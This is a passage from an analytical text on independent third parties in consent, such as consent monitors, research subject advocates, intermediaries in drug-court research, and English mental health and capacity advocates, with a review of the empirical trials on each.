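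Payment can weaken a third party even when it comes from someone with no stake in whether the person consents. The state pays for most police station lawyers in England and Wales, so they don't depend on the detectives for money. But since 2008 they have received a fixed fee for each case, however long it takes. This rewards lawyers who arrive for the interview and leave straight after it, and most lawyers in the study of 32 children worked roughly that way. Lawyers must contact a client within 45 minutes of accepting a case, though several complained that custody staff often did not answer the telephone. The more familiar problem arises when the party asking for consent pays the third party, as when research institutions pay their own consent monitors.

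Jackson had no fee to protect, and there is no reason to doubt that she was on Campbell's side, but she had other loyalties as well. A foster mother may want her son to be honest, and a magistrate is used to believing police officers. If such a person refuses an officer's request to help with one more interview, she implies that he is acting improperly. A lawyer can refuse without giving offence because everyone involved expects it.

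Even lawyers depend on the police for access. One told the researchers that a notice on the custody suite door read "No Solicitors", and that he could no longer reach the custody officers to argue for a client. A third party who relies on the person seeking consent for access has a reason to stay on good terms with that person. Regular volunteers have the same reason, and a parent who wants to take a child home that night has a stronger one.

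It matters who chooses the third party. In Campbell's case a police officer asked Jackson to take the role. In Maryland the police have to arrange the call, but they do not pick the lawyer who answers. Under *Etridge* the wife chooses the solicitor, which protects her from the bank but not from a husband who tells her whom to name. The solicitor normally cannot block the loan by refusing to sign. If he thinks the loan is bad for her, he must tell her, but Lord Nicholls left the decision to her and expected the solicitor to stop acting only in exceptional cases where she is obviously being badly wronged.

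## How consent monitors and research subject advocates work

In American medical research, an ethics board can send a consent monitor. At some institutions, the researcher cannot enrol a person if the monitor finds the consent unsound. A solicitor who advises a wife under *Etridge* has less power, and can usually only tell her that the loan is a bad idea. A research subject advocate looks after the interests of everyone studied at a research centre, but works mainly by advising researchers and committees.

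### An auditor for people in institutions

The National Commission first proposed the consent monitor to protect people living in mental hospitals, nursing homes and similar places. It also suggested a "neutral person" for patients whose own doctor wants to study them. The Department of Health, Education, and Welfare's *Protection of Human Subjects* (March 1978) contains the Commission's recommendations, under which ethics boards would appoint a "consent auditor" to watch the request and decide whether the person consented, could not consent but assented, or objected. Assent required less understanding than consent, but the person still had to know what the researchers would do, choose it freely, say so clearly and be aware that they could stop.

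The auditor also had to consider how long the person had lived in the institution and what choices they had been able to make there. A woman who has not chosen her own supper for twenty years may agree to a blood test simply because she is used to agreeing. Sometimes the auditor returned during the study to check that the person was still willing.

A board could choose whether to appoint an auditor if the study carried minimal risk or might benefit the people in it. It had to appoint one if the study carried more than minimal risk and offered them no direct benefit. An objection was final in studies that required an auditor, but a court could sometimes override it in the others.

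In November the department issued proposed regulations, also titled *Protection of Human Subjects* (1978), which made the auditor more independent. The Commission had asked only that the auditor answer to the board and have no other part in the study. The department's version barred the auditor from working for the institution running or sponsoring the research, or for the one where the person lived. The department worried that protection would be uneven if researchers and institutions decided who was capable of consenting. It had considered relying on court findings of incompetence instead, but courts had ruled on only a small proportion of residents.

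The department also asked for comments on a stricter scheme, in which every study of these residents would have an auditor to judge whether each person could consent. Anyone the auditor found incapable of consenting could take part only if both their legal representative and a separate "advocate" agreed. The advocate would judge whether taking part was in the person's interests.

The regulations never became final, reportedly in part because of opposition to mandatory auditors. Twenty years later, the National Bioethics Advisory Commission, which was set up to advise the President, described what had happened in *Informed Consent and Limitations on Decisionmaking Capacity* (1998). By contrast, the protections the earlier commission proposed for children largely became law, according to Patricia Backlar, a member of the 1998 commission, in Relias Media's *Protect research subjects who have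 mental disorders*.

### An optional power

By 1998, people who agreed that vulnerable participants needed more protection still disagreed about who should provide it. A team of Canadian scholars thought that a member of the research team who knew about dementia could usually monitor consent. They wanted an outsider if there was a real danger of conflict of interest, or if the study carried more than minimal risk and offered no direct benefit. Philip Bein, a legal analyst, wanted independent patient advocates. He doubted that ethics boards could run such a system, because the boards would be too responsive to their own institutions. Richard Bonnie, a law professor, opposed any single federal requirement. He preferred to let boards choose from a menu that included recorded interviews, second opinions and follow-up questions to test understanding.

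The commission also examined study plans and consent forms. It found no adequate description of how researchers would assess whether someone could consent, and no method for making sure that people joined freely. One study offered free health care to those who enrolled. *An Overview of the Issues*, another chapter of the same report, mentions concerns about whether boards at some large research centres could monitor the studies they had approved.

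The Department of Health and Human Services gave the government's reply in January 2001, in its *Analysis and Proposed Actions Regarding the NBAC Report*. Its working group agreed in principle with the recommendation on assessing capacity, but left it to the office that oversees research to take "whatever actions it deems appropriate". The group proposed another round of public comment on several of the larger changes.

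The working group made one useful objection, that protections should cover anyone whose ability to decide is impaired, whatever the cause. About one American in five has a mental disorder in a given year, and most of them can make major decisions about their lives. A person with a serious infection may be far less able to follow an explanation than someone with well-controlled bipolar disorder.

Federal rules now allow an ethics board to observe consent or to have a third party do so. This power covers far more people than the 1978 proposals did, because it isn't limited to residents of institutions. But the rules don't require a board to use it merely because a study is risky or its participants are vulnerable, or require the observer to come from outside the research institution.

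### One monitored consent

Suppose the neurologist who wants her epilepsy patient to join a drug trial works at Northwestern University in Illinois, and the ethics board has heard that her team rushes people through consent. Northwestern's *SOP* (2023), a standard operating procedure, allows the board to observe consent after such an allegation. The board may also observe consent as part of routine checks, because it thinks observation could improve consent in a particular study, or because it wants someone other than the researcher to confirm that nothing important has changed.

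The board or a senior official chooses the observer, in this case a compliance officer from the board's own staff. She and the neurologist agree on a date, so the neurologist knows in advance which conversation the officer will observe. The officer then reads the study plan and consent form so she can tell if the neurologist leaves something out.

Just before the conversation, the officer introduces herself to the patient, explains why she is there and asks his permission to stay. She listens while the neurologist describes the trial. If the patient asks a question the neurologist can't answer, the officer may answer it, provided she is qualified to.

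The officer has to decide whether the neurologist explained the written information accurately, whether the patient apparently understood it, and whether he consented freely. She records her findings on a checklist. If she is satisfied, she puts that in writing. If she finds the process inadequate, she notes that the consent is not legally effective, and the neurologist may not enter the patient into the trial. Presumably the neurologist can ask him again, properly.

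Afterwards she discusses what she saw with the neurologist and gives her a written report. She also returns to observe at least one more conversation, with another patient if necessary, to see whether the neurologist has corrected any faults. Much of the procedure is therefore meant to improve how the neurologist asks for consent, and later patients may benefit more than the first.

Other institutions arrange the monitor's work differently. The consulting firm Huron's *SOP* (2022), posted by the hospital group Parkview, is a shorter template. The University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) expects its monitors to take a more active part in the consent conversation.

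| | Northwestern | Huron template | UCLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may observe | Board staff or members, or an outsider the board hires | The same, or someone the investigator recommends | Quality improvement staff, or another qualified person the board chooses |
| Who judges the consent | The observer | The observer | The monitor, together with the participant and the investigator |
| What may follow if it is unsound | No enrolment | No enrolment | More time to decide, or no enrolment |
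| Who hears afterwards | The person who asked for consent | Not specified | The investigator and the board |

Northwestern's procedure has the same document number as Huron's template and much of the same wording, so the two institutions probably did not decide separately to let a negative finding bar enrolment. A template can spread a strong rule quickly, but a hospital that adopts the template may never apply the rule.

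At UCLA the monitor must ask questions that the participant can't answer with yes or no. For example, "What will you do if the new pills make you dizzy?" would reveal more than "Do you understand the side effects?" But the monitor, the participant and the investigator then decide together whether the participant should enrol, so a monitor who thinks the participant is only trying to please his doctor would have to say so in front of him and the investigator.

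A monitor who has the study plan can judge fairly well whether an explanation was accurate. She will find it much harder to judge whether the patient consented freely, because a man who is afraid of losing his neurologist may look relaxed. The 1998 commission thought it could be desirable for someone to talk separately with participants about why they had agreed to take part. None of the three procedures requires such a private conversation.

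At Northwestern, the board decides whether to send a monitor, who can stop an enrolment. An appropriate adult, by contrast, has to be present but has no veto.

### Who pays the monitor

In 1978 the department proposed an auditor with no ties to the institution. Northwestern's compliance officer works for the university, which benefits from research grants and from a good record with regulators. Northwestern's procedure and Huron's template both allow the board to hire an independent person instead and pay them from the investigator's funds.

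This arrangement lets a board with little money send an outsider. It is also better than letting the neurologist hire the monitor herself, because she cannot simply replace someone who is too strict. But a monitor who wants more of this work may not want to be known for making researchers lose participants. It would be safer for the board to charge every study a small fee and pay its monitors from the common fund, so that no monitor is paid by the researcher they are watching.

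Huron's option of using someone the investigator recommends is harder to defend. Another epilepsy specialist might be the first to notice that the neurologist had skipped a side effect, but would probably know her and might be reluctant to report her.

*Governor Signs Off on State Law Requiring Oversight* (2016) describes a law that lets a state ombudsman monitor the treatment of people in drug trials at the University of Minnesota's psychiatry department. Minnesota passed the law more than a decade after a participant killed himself. The ombudsman does not need the university's approval to keep the job, but the new powers covered only that department.

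### Research subject advocates

Around 2001 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, began paying for a more permanent kind of protector, the research subject advocate. Its National Center for Research Resources created the post at the General Clinical Research Centers, which were NIH-funded units for studies on people. According to *Human subject protection gets a boost with research advocates* (2003), there were soon more than 100 advocates. The NIH funded them, but they worked at the institutions whose research they checked, and each institution could largely decide what its advocate did.

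Susan Margitic, the advocate at Wake Forest University Medical Center in North Carolina, did much of her work before any participant arrived. She helped researchers plan how they would detect harm and when they would act on it. If a drug could damage the kidneys, for instance, they had to specify which blood test result would make them reduce the dose or stop. She presented a safety review of each study to the centre's own committee, which had to approve it before the ethics board did. She also kept her own record of harm to participants and organised workshops for researchers.

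Margitic also checked consent forms and watched researchers or their staff use them. Some advocates elsewhere spent much more time in the clinic, where they watched the consent process and interviewed participants to find out whether they understood the study they had joined.

An advocate who notices that a study has no plan for dealing with kidney damage may protect a participant better than one who sits beside him while he signs. But the participant may never meet that advocate, and she can't help him refuse if she is in a committee meeting when someone asks for his consent.

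In 2006 the NIH began replacing the centres with larger grants called Clinical and Translational Science Awards, which support research across a whole institution. An advocate's job then depended more on how each institution organised its research support. The role has survived in at least some places, including the Mayo Clinic, where Cheryl Thomas is a research subject advocate.

Some people in Mayo's studies complain to Thomas that they had no chance to read the consent form before signing it. Thomas warns that people who are handed a form already folded to the signature page will understand that the researcher wants them to sign it without reading it. Others dislike having the whole document read aloud, because they stop listening and don't want to prolong it with questions. Thomas also criticises questions such as "You know what that is, right?" after a coordinator mentions an EKG, a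 test of the heart's electrical activity, because most people will say yes to avoid embarrassment.

Thomas advises researchers to say at the start that taking part is voluntary. Otherwise, people uninterested in research may feel that they have to sit through the full explanation before they can refuse. Saying this takes almost no effort, and it lets people know they can refuse before they have taken up half an hour of the researcher's time.

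Complaints like these can reveal problems an observer would miss, but they come only from people who chose to speak to an advocate. Someone who joined a study because he was afraid of his doctor may be just as afraid to complain. Thomas also argues that well-informed people are more likely to stay in studies. This gives researchers a good reason to listen, but not when someone would be better off leaving.

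### Witnesses, children's advocates and substitute askers

An impartial witness attends when neither the participant nor their legal representative can read. ICH E6, the international guideline on good clinical practice that governs drug trials in many countries, requires this person to be independent of the trial and stay for the whole consent discussion. The witness signs to confirm that the researcher explained the information accurately, that the participant apparently understood it, and that consent was freely given. The 2025 revision, E6(R3), allows the witness to attend remotely.

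Northwestern's observer has to answer almost the same questions as the witness but is better equipped, because she has read the study plan and can block enrolment. The witness doesn't need any medical knowledge, and mainly makes sure that the form the participant signs matches what the researcher read out. A witness on a video call can still do this, but may not notice a relative in the corner of the room nodding at the participant to agree.

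The agency acting as guardian for a child in state care may be too busy or too distant to protect the child. American rules therefore require an advocate for such a child in certain studies, mainly those that carry more than minimal risk and offer no direct benefit. The advocate serves in addition to the guardian and must agree to act in the child's best interests for as long as the child takes part. The advocate may not have any other connection with the research, the researcher or the guardian organisation, although a member of the ethics board may serve. The role resembles the one the department proposed for adults in 1978, but the rules do not expressly give the child's advocate a veto.

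When a patient depends on the doctor running a study, some guidelines call for someone else to ask for consent. The 2013 version of the Declaration of Helsinki, an international statement of research ethics that Dekking and colleagues reviewed, requires this person to be "completely independent" of the relationship between doctor and patient. The American Medical Association's guidance adds that someone other than the treating doctor could remain available to answer questions during the trial.

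A substitute of this kind is not a third party, because they are the one asking for consent. The epilepsy patient no longer has to refuse his neurologist directly, and a separate appointment with a stranger may make it clearer that the trial is not part of his ordinary care. But the substitute still wants an answer from him, and nobody is watching how they ask.

### Watching conversations instead of correcting forms

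In 2007 the bioethicists Thomas May and Ryan Spellecy proposed making consent monitoring routine. Relias Media's *Consent monitoring proposed to improve informed consent* explains their reasoning. Ethics boards spend many hours trying to make consent forms complete and easy to understand, but every added detail makes a form harder to read. May and Spellecy would let the form be as long as necessary and treat it like the leaflet in a box of pills, which people consult when they have a question. Teams of monitors would make sure participants understood the study and report to the board.

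The role was modeled on the ethics consultation services in many hospitals, whose staff talk to patients and families about difficult treatment decisions. The staff do not treat a signature as proof that someone understood, and patients who signed consent forms have still successfully sued hospitals.

The proposal would shift a board's attention from consent forms to the conversation, where a researcher can hurry or flatter someone into agreeing. But correcting a form protects everyone who later receives it, including people whose conversations no monitor attends. Monitors also use the form to judge whether the researcher's explanation was accurate, so if it omits a risk and nobody has reviewed it carefully, a monitor may approve an explanation that omits the same risk.

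Cost is the most obvious objection. May and Spellecy estimated that a board would need between one and 20 extra staff, and hoped that NIH grants would pay for them. If a board's studies enrol 4,000 people a year, and a monitor can attend four conversations a day on 200 days a year, the board would need five full-time monitors to attend every conversation. One monitor could attend a fifth of them, but the researchers should not know in advance which ones. For some social research done outside hospitals, May and Spellecy suggested recording the conversation for later review, which would also make random checks easier.

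Monitoring also intrudes on the person it is meant to protect. A patient who has just heard a frightening diagnosis may not want a compliance officer listening while he discusses it. Northwestern requires the patient's permission for a monitor to attend, but someone who finds it hard to refuse his doctor may find it equally hard to refuse the monitor. If only people with a psychiatric diagnosis had monitors, those able to decide for themselves might reasonably feel insulted.

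Ethics boards differ a great deal in how they use independent monitors. Silverman (2011), in *Protecting Vulnerable Research Subjects in Critical Care Trials*, describes a survey of 104 American boards about research on adults with impaired capacity. Only 13% always or very frequently required an independent monitor to check that taking part was consistent with the patient's interests, while 75% regularly required researchers to seek consent again once patients had recovered the ability to decide. The 13% figure is only a rough guide to how common consent monitors are, because these monitors follow the patient through the study and may not observe the consent process.

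Researchers' judgements of capacity also vary, as the department feared in 1978. In two large trials with patients on breathing machines, about 1% gave their own consent, and relatives or other representatives consented for the rest. The share who consented for themselves ranged from none to 16.3% across hospitals. Some hospitals may have had more alert patients, but many also had no specific plan for assessing who could decide. An independent monitor at each hospital could have checked those judgements, but without a common standard, the monitors' judgements might vary just as much.

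## What intermediaries change in research consent

A research intermediary is a neutral person whose job, unlike a consent monitor's, is to meet potential participants in private before they decide whether to join a study. A few experiments have tested intermediaries and similar helpers. Some assigned helpers at random, so their results are easier to interpret than those from police stations, where custody officers choose which adult suspects get an appropriate adult.

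### A trial in a drug court

A drug court puts defendants with drug problems into treatment under a judge's supervision, often in place of an ordinary sentence. If a researcher asks a defendant to join a study, the defendant may well wonder whether the judge will hear about a refusal.

Festinger, Dugosh and colleagues (2011), in *Do research intermediaries reduce perceived coercion to enter research trials*, randomly assigned 84 drug court clients to the usual consent process with or without an intermediary. Festinger explains in *Empirical Assessment of Informed Consent, Voluntariness, and Social Harms in Research* (2017) that the intermediaries were doctoral students in psychology from a local university. None worked for the research team, the treatment programme or the court. They were present while the researcher asked for consent, met each client alone to discuss any questions and worries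 before the client signed, and left their contact details in case of trouble later.

Clients who had an intermediary were less likely to believe that taking part might affect how treatment and court staff saw them. The team called this preliminary evidence. In a grant summary on the database Grantome, the team reported that the intermediary reduced perceived coercion but had no effect on what clients understood or remembered.

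The clients in the comparison group had no extra conversation with anyone, so the trial can't show whether the intermediary's independence mattered or whether half an hour with any friendly person would have had the same effect. It also can't separate the effect of the private talk from the effect of the intermediary's presence in the room, which might have made the researcher more careful.

### Measuring pressure

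The team developed its own questionnaire, the Coercion Assessment Scale. In the 2014 version, a client reads 13 statements about joining the study and marks how true each is of him, from "not at all" to "a lot". Some are general, such as a statement that he could not say no. Most concern particular people, including the judge and his probation officer, case manager, attorney and family, and one concerns the money. This detail is useful because a researcher who learns that a client is worried about his case manager can address it.

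People who answered the questionnaire again three to five days later gave exactly the same answers 87% of the time on average. People who reported pressure on a more general questionnaire also scored higher on this one. So did people who tend to think that outside forces control their lives, perhaps because they are easier to pressure or because they describe most of their decisions that way.

The trial probably used an earlier version of the scale or counted only some of the statements, because thirteen answers scored from 1 to 4 add up to at least 13, but Festinger's chart shows the scores on an axis from 6 to 12. The finding that the team stressed is also narrow, because it concerns only what staff would think of the client. A client could stop worrying about the judge and still feel unable to turn down the money.

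A lower score is an improvement only if the client's new belief is true. If the judge thinks better of clients who join studies, an intermediary who persuades a client otherwise makes him feel freer by misleading him. Festinger accepts that clients may be right or wrong to think their well-being depends on cooperating, and suggests using their answers both to correct false fears and to deal with real ones. A private talk can correct a false fear, but dealing with a real one might require the court to agree never to learn who refused.

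Festinger's team also measured perceived coercion to test whether payment puts pressure on people in treatment for addiction. They randomly assigned participants to receive between $10 and $160, in cash or gift cards, for attending a follow-up appointment. Perceived coercion did not differ significantly between the amounts. Payment may not coerce people, or someone who badly needs $160 may feel that he wants to come and so not feel coerced.

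Other researchers have found little reported pressure among similar people. For *Personal Control Over Decisions to Participate in Research* (2018), researchers asked people with histories of both addiction and criminal justice supervision why they had joined a trial of naltrexone, a drug that helps to prevent relapse. Most said they had felt firmly in control of the decision, and few reported pressure or threats. If that is typical, an intermediary has little pressure to remove in most cases. But these answers may understate the pressure, because people who fear that a court will punish them for refusing may also fear that it will see what they tell researchers. *Voluntariness of Consent to Research*, an article in a research ethics journal, describes voluntariness as harder to investigate than disclosure or capacity.

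### Quizzes with corrections

Festinger, Ratanadilok and colleagues (2007) found that 85 drug court clients remembered less than 35% of the consent information within two weeks of joining a study (*Neuropsychological functioning and recall of research consent information among drug court clients*). Clients with better reading, memory and attention remembered more.

To improve recall of consent information, Festinger, Dugosh and colleagues (2010), in *Corrected feedback*, quizzed 135 people two weeks after they had joined a study and again at one, two and three months. A randomly chosen group heard the right answer whenever they got one wrong, and the others took the same quizzes without corrections. The corrected group recalled significantly more overall and did better on each of the main topics: procedures, protections, and risks and benefits.

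Even so, the corrected group remembered an average of only 65% of the information. The researchers suspected that some clients had little reason to learn it, so in a pilot study they offered $5 for each correct answer on a quiz a week later. Paid clients scored 65% and unpaid clients 42%. The gap was widest on risks and benefits, where the scores were 55% and 15%. The team then combined payment with monthly corrections. By the fifth quiz, clients who received both scored 83%, while those who only took the quizzes had fallen from 69% to 59%.

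These methods do not need an independent person. Any research assistant with an answer sheet can correct a quiz, and corrections from the research team worked well.

### One tool for understanding, another for pressure

The results suggest that poor understanding and pressure need different remedies. A client who cannot remember the side effects has a problem with reading, memory, attention or motivation, which one conversation with a sympathetic student won't do much to fix. A client who is afraid of the judge may already know the side effects well, and telling him that he got question 11 right won't make him less afraid.

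But the two procedures were not tested on equal terms. Clients in the feedback group heard corrections several times over three months, and the researchers measured their progress with the same quiz. Clients in the other trial met the intermediary before they signed. The corrections began two weeks after clients had joined, so they could help clients decide whether to stay in the study but not whether to join.

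The quiz may also have failed to measure what the intermediary taught. The version Festinger reproduces has 15 questions, on topics such as how many groups there are, what the risks are and whom to contact about an injury. None covers whether the client may refuse or leave, or what would happen if he did. A client could have learned from the intermediary that the judge would not hold a refusal against him, and this would not have raised his score.

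The client's belief about the judge may itself be a misunderstanding of the study. Misunderstanding and pressure overlap here, as they did in the Haitian trial, where some participants thought that a "volunteer" could not leave. The intermediary probably improved clients' understanding of the consequences of refusing, while the quizzes improved most of the rest of their understanding.

An institution could use both corrected quizzes and an intermediary. The original plan in Grantome's *Improving the Ethics of Consent in Drug Abuse Research* was to randomly assign clients to the usual consent process, corrected quizzes, an intermediary, or both. Besides having a friendly talk with clients, the intermediary was to monitor the consent process and speak up for them to the research staff.

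### Patients who think a trial is treatment

Some misunderstandings, including the therapeutic misconception, can persist after a correct explanation. *False hopes and best data* (Appelbaum, Roth and colleagues, 1987) described psychiatric patients who understood that their treatment would be chosen at random and that some people would get a placebo, but still expected to receive whatever was best for them personally. According to PsychiatryOnline, 60% of 88 participants did not know that assignment was random, half thought that researchers would adjust their dose to suit their needs, and 44% didn't realise that they might get a placebo.

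An outsider might correct this mistake more easily than the patient's own doctor. The patient expects personal care from his doctor because she normally gives it, so even when she explains that a computer will choose his pills, he may assume she will make sure he gets the right ones.

Members of the same team tested independent educators in four psychiatric studies. Benson, Roth and colleagues (1988), in *Information disclosure, subject understanding, and informed consent in psychiatric research*, observed 88 consent sessions, apparently with the same patients, and compared the researchers' usual explanations with three experimental methods. The educators gave the most complete information. Patients who received better information understood more, but diagnosis and severity of illness mattered more than the explanation. Patients with schizophrenia and the most unwell patients tended to understand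 least, and the team expected better explanations to help severely ill patients much less than others.

These educators were independent of the investigators, so the study is a fair test of whether an outsider can explain a trial well. It doesn't show that patients learned more because the educators were independent, since a researcher who covered every point as thoroughly might have done equally well.

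*Improving Understanding of Research Consent Disclosures Among Persons With Mental Illness* (Stiles, Poythress and colleagues, 2001) reports a less encouraging result from Florida. The researchers asked 241 people to consider joining a trial of an invented drug, petrinone. Of these, 79 had schizophrenia, 82 had depression and 80 were waiting for jury duty. They randomly assigned some participants to a facilitator, who introduced herself as someone there to help them understand. She stopped the reader after each of the form's 13 sections, asked the participant to state the main points, and urged them to ask questions at once. The HRA recommends a similar check.

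The facilitator did not improve understanding overall. People with depression and people from the jury pool scored slightly higher on a multiple-choice test when she was there, but people with schizophrenia scored lower. Stiles and colleagues thought that the extra person and repeated interruptions might have confused them.

Participants without a facilitator could hear the sections they had misunderstood again and retake the multiple-choice test, up to twice. Their average score rose from 12.3 to 14.6 out of 15. Of the 36 people with schizophrenia in this group, 30 eventually got every answer right. Some of them may have learned only the answers to that test, since the questions didn't change.

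A research assistant played the facilitator. Everyone knew that nobody would take petrinone, and no participant had a real doctor to disappoint. The experiment is therefore a reasonable test of whether a third person helps someone understand a consent form, but it could not have detected whether that person relieves pressure to consent. The team also excluded ten patients with signs of cognitive impairment from the analysis, though they might have needed the most help.

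### Three meetings with a counsellor

*Comprehension during informed consent in a less-developed country* (Fitzgerald, Marotte and colleagues, 2002) reports a much larger improvement in a study of HIV transmission in Haiti, which required people to pass an oral test on the consent form before they could enrol. The pass mark was 12 out of 15. Three of the first 15 people passed after a single meeting with a physician, and 24 of the next 30 passed after three meetings with a counsellor. Mantell (2002) adds that the counsellor was a Haitian social worker who used visual props.

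The pass rate rose from 20% to 80%, which is very unlikely to be chance even with only 45 people. But the researchers did not assign people at random, and the second group also had a different person explaining the study, more meetings and visual aids. The counsellor probably worked for the study, so the result is better evidence that patience and a familiar culture help than that independence does.

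The test itself also protected people, because failing it kept them out of the study. Most appropriate adults and advocates lack this power to block. But the test could only detect a lack of understanding, so a woman could score 15 even if she was joining because a community leader expected it.

A grant for further consent research in Haiti, also on Grantome, listed the influence of family and community leaders and the lack of basic health care among the limits on free choice there. A counsellor might help someone stand up to a relative but can't provide the missing health care. Paul Farmer of Harvard Medical School made a similar point in a commentary that Mantell quotes, writing that there was "no magic bullet" that would make such research ethical and that researchers had to link their work to the services poor people were asking for.

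### More time or more independence

Flory and Emanuel's 2004 review of trials, *Interventions to improve research participants' understanding in informed consent for research*, found that videos and better forms had had limited success. The most effective method seemed to be having "a study team member or a neutral educator" spend more time talking with each person. The review treats these two helpers as interchangeable. They may be when the task is explaining a study, but a member of the study team is a poor choice of listener for someone who is afraid to turn the study down.

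*Improving understanding in the research informed consent process* (Nishimura and colleagues, 2013) covers 54 methods that researchers had tested in randomised trials by September 2010. Six involved a longer discussion, and three of those significantly improved understanding. The reviewers pooled the four discussion trials with suitable data and reported an average gain of 0.53 standard deviations in their summary but 1.03 in their detailed results. A typical person who had the longer discussion would outscore about 70% of those who didn't if the lower figure is correct, and about 85% if the higher one is.

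Better forms produced a bigger average gain, of 1.73 standard deviations, but the results varied enormously from trial to trial and were larger when the study on offer was imaginary. Longer discussions worked better in real studies. The review includes these three trials of extra explanation, all with patients whom researchers were asking to join real studies:

| Extra explanation | Patients | Average score without it | Average score with it |
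|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone conversation with an oncology nurse | 230 with cancer | 66% | 83% |
| Further conversation with the enrolling doctor | 113 with HIV | 60% | 63% |
| Procedure to make doctors disclose everything | 57 with cancer | 62% | 74% |

The small gain from talking to the enrolling doctor could easily be chance. The nurse may have succeeded for reasons other than not being the doctor. The patients had different illnesses and took different tests, and a telephone call may reach a patient after he has had time to think of questions.

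A helper who only explains may not need to be human. In an experiment the review describes, Bickmore and colleagues had an interactive computer character guide some people through a consent form and a human guide others. The two groups understood about equally well. Among people with adequate health literacy, both did better than those who read the form alone. Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Misconception* reports that in a randomised trial published in 2017, an educational video reduced the therapeutic misconception without making people less willing to take part in the hypothetical studies they were offered.

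A later review, *Barriers to Change in the Informed Consent Process*, based on searches from 2014, found five tested instruments for judging consent, all of which concentrated on understanding or on the therapeutic misconception. It found no gold standard for comparing consent procedures. Researchers who test a neutral helper with one of these instruments will learn whether she explains the study well, but little about whether she makes it easier to refuse.

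### Whether anyone says no

Intermediaries could matter most to clients who would otherwise agree to join a study they do not want to join. Few trials were designed to identify these clients. The drug court team planned to compare how many people consented and how many later dropped out, but its reported findings are about perceived coercion, understanding and recall.

The Coercion Assessment Scale can't fill the gap, because most of its statements are about why someone joined. That also makes a fall in the average score ambiguous. Suppose ten clients join under the usual process, eight with a score of 15 and two frightened ones with a score of 35, for an average of 19. If an intermediary prevents two unsound consents by helping the frightened clients refuse, the average among those who join drops to 15, though the other eight feel no freer. The average would also drop to 15 if she calmed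 the two frightened clients and they joined, in which case she may have helped the researcher recruit.

Eighty-four people are too few to show, by counting refusals, whether an intermediary changes how often people consent. If 90% of clients normally agree and an intermediary reduces this to 80%, two groups of 42 would differ by about four people, which could easily happen by chance. Researchers would need about 200 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a real difference of that size.

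Among the trials that Nishimura and colleagues reviewed, those that tracked enrolment in a real study nearly always found that it stayed the same or rose. Enrolment fell only in the trial that required doctors to disclose everything to cancer patients. The reviewers thought this pattern should reassure investigators. It is less reassuring about whether the methods protect people, because a method that helped frightened people to refuse would normally reduce enrolment unless it also persuaded others to join. But most of the methods were forms, videos and explanations, and nobody designed them to make refusing easier.

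Some people also decide before an intermediary could reach them. *Barriers to Change in the Informed Consent Process* cites three studies with evidence that people make up their minds before the consent discussion begins. People are more likely to join when the doctor is friendly and easy to talk to, and an intermediary who first appears when the consent form is presented may be too late to offset that. The same review found that nearly all the patients surveyed about their satisfaction with the consent process had agreed to take part, so the results include very little from people who refused, including any who found refusing hard.

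In a better trial, a person with no link to the court could ask each client in confidence, before anyone brings up signing, whether he would join if nobody could ever learn that he had refused. The researchers would then randomly assign clients to the usual consent process, to an extra conversation with a member of the research team, or to an equally long conversation with an intermediary. By comparing the confidential answers with the final decisions, they could count how many unwilling clients joined anyway and how many willing ones declined. Comparing the two groups that had an extra conversation would show whether the intermediary's independence has any effect beyond that of the added time.

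Such a trial would have to be large. If half of the unwilling clients normally join and an intermediary cuts this to 35%, the researchers would need about 170 unwilling clients in each group. If one client in five is unwilling, they would have to approach about 850 people per group, probably in several courts. Emanuel argued in *Study needed on consent process* that "just a few million bucks" would pay for rigorous tests of the main ways to improve consent, a small fraction of the billions spent on clinical research each year.

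## Patient advocates and assessors of living organ donors

English law gives some patients a third party who works for the patient alone. An independent mental health advocate helps people detained in hospital under the Mental Health Act 1983. An independent mental capacity advocate represents people who cannot make an important decision for themselves and have no relative or friend to speak for them. Neither advocate can stop a treatment. The rules are much stricter when a healthy person offers a kidney to a relative. Surgeons may not remove the kidney until a public authority has approved the donation, and the authority relies heavily on an independent assessor's private interview with the donor.

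### Two advocates without a veto

In England, most detained psychiatric patients and people being treated under compulsory orders outside hospital qualify for a mental health advocate. People held for a few hours or days under emergency powers generally do not. According to Rethink Mental Illness' *Advocacy for mental health*, advocates are independent of the health service and social services, and their help is usually free.

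Leila's advocate can explain why the hospital is detaining her, what drugs the doctors propose and how to appeal to a tribunal. The advocate may meet her in private, question the staff who treat her and, if Leila agrees, read her records. But doctors may give a detained patient many treatments for mental disorder without consent, so they may give Leila the drug even if she clearly refuses it with her advocate beside her. They need an independent second doctor's approval to continue medication without her consent for more than three months. The advocate has to rely on persuasion, for instance by helping Leila ask for a lower dose.

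Under the Mental Capacity Act, a hospital must call in a capacity advocate before giving serious treatment to a patient who lacks the capacity to consent, if there is nobody suitable to consult except paid staff. This would apply, for example, if a surgeon wanted to amputate the leg of an 81-year-old man with dementia who could not understand the decision and had outlived his family. The hospital can go ahead without an advocate only if the treatment is urgent. The same duty applies before the health service or the council places such a patient in a care home for more than eight weeks.

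Arthur's advocate may see him alone and read the relevant records. She tries to work out what he would have wanted, looks for alternatives and can ask for another medical opinion. The surgeon must take her report into account but may disagree with it. Because Arthur cannot consent, the surgeon must act in his best interests. An advocate who could forbid the operation would in effect be deciding for him, as a guardian does. If she thinks the surgeon is wrong, she can challenge the decision, and the dispute may go to the Court of Protection.

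### What patients valued

The main evaluation of mental health advocates, *The Right to Be Heard* (Newbigging, Ridley and colleagues, 2012), reviewed the quality of the service across England soon after it began in 2009. The team held focus groups with 75 people and interviewed another 214, at eight sites. The article *When you haven't got much of a voice* reports that 90 of these 289 people were patients entitled to an advocate. Satisfied patients mostly described being well supported, and less often described a tangible change in their care or treatment.

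That pattern resembles what vulnerable suspects told researchers about appropriate adults. The study of advocates had no comparison group, so it cannot show how often they change decisions. A patient may not know that her doctor lowered a dose because the advocate had asked about it, and a patient who had an advocate and went home after a tribunal might have gone home without one.

In 2014 Newbigging's team wrote that some psychiatric wards had no access to an advocacy service, and that only a minority of eligible patients had an advocate's support with a tribunal. One reason was that the professionals who were supposed to promote the service did not properly understand who was entitled to it. As in police stations, people often went without a third party because of what staff did or failed to do.

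Capacity advocates are harder to evaluate by interview, because the people they represent may be unable to say whether they were represented well. The Department of Health's report on the advocacy service's fifth year, 2011/12, found that some areas used advocates far more often than others, and that differences in population could not fully explain this. A useful study would record what surgeons planned before reading the advocate's report and what they did afterwards. It would also need similar cases without an advocate, since surgeons sometimes change their plans for other reasons.

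### From asking to automatic referral

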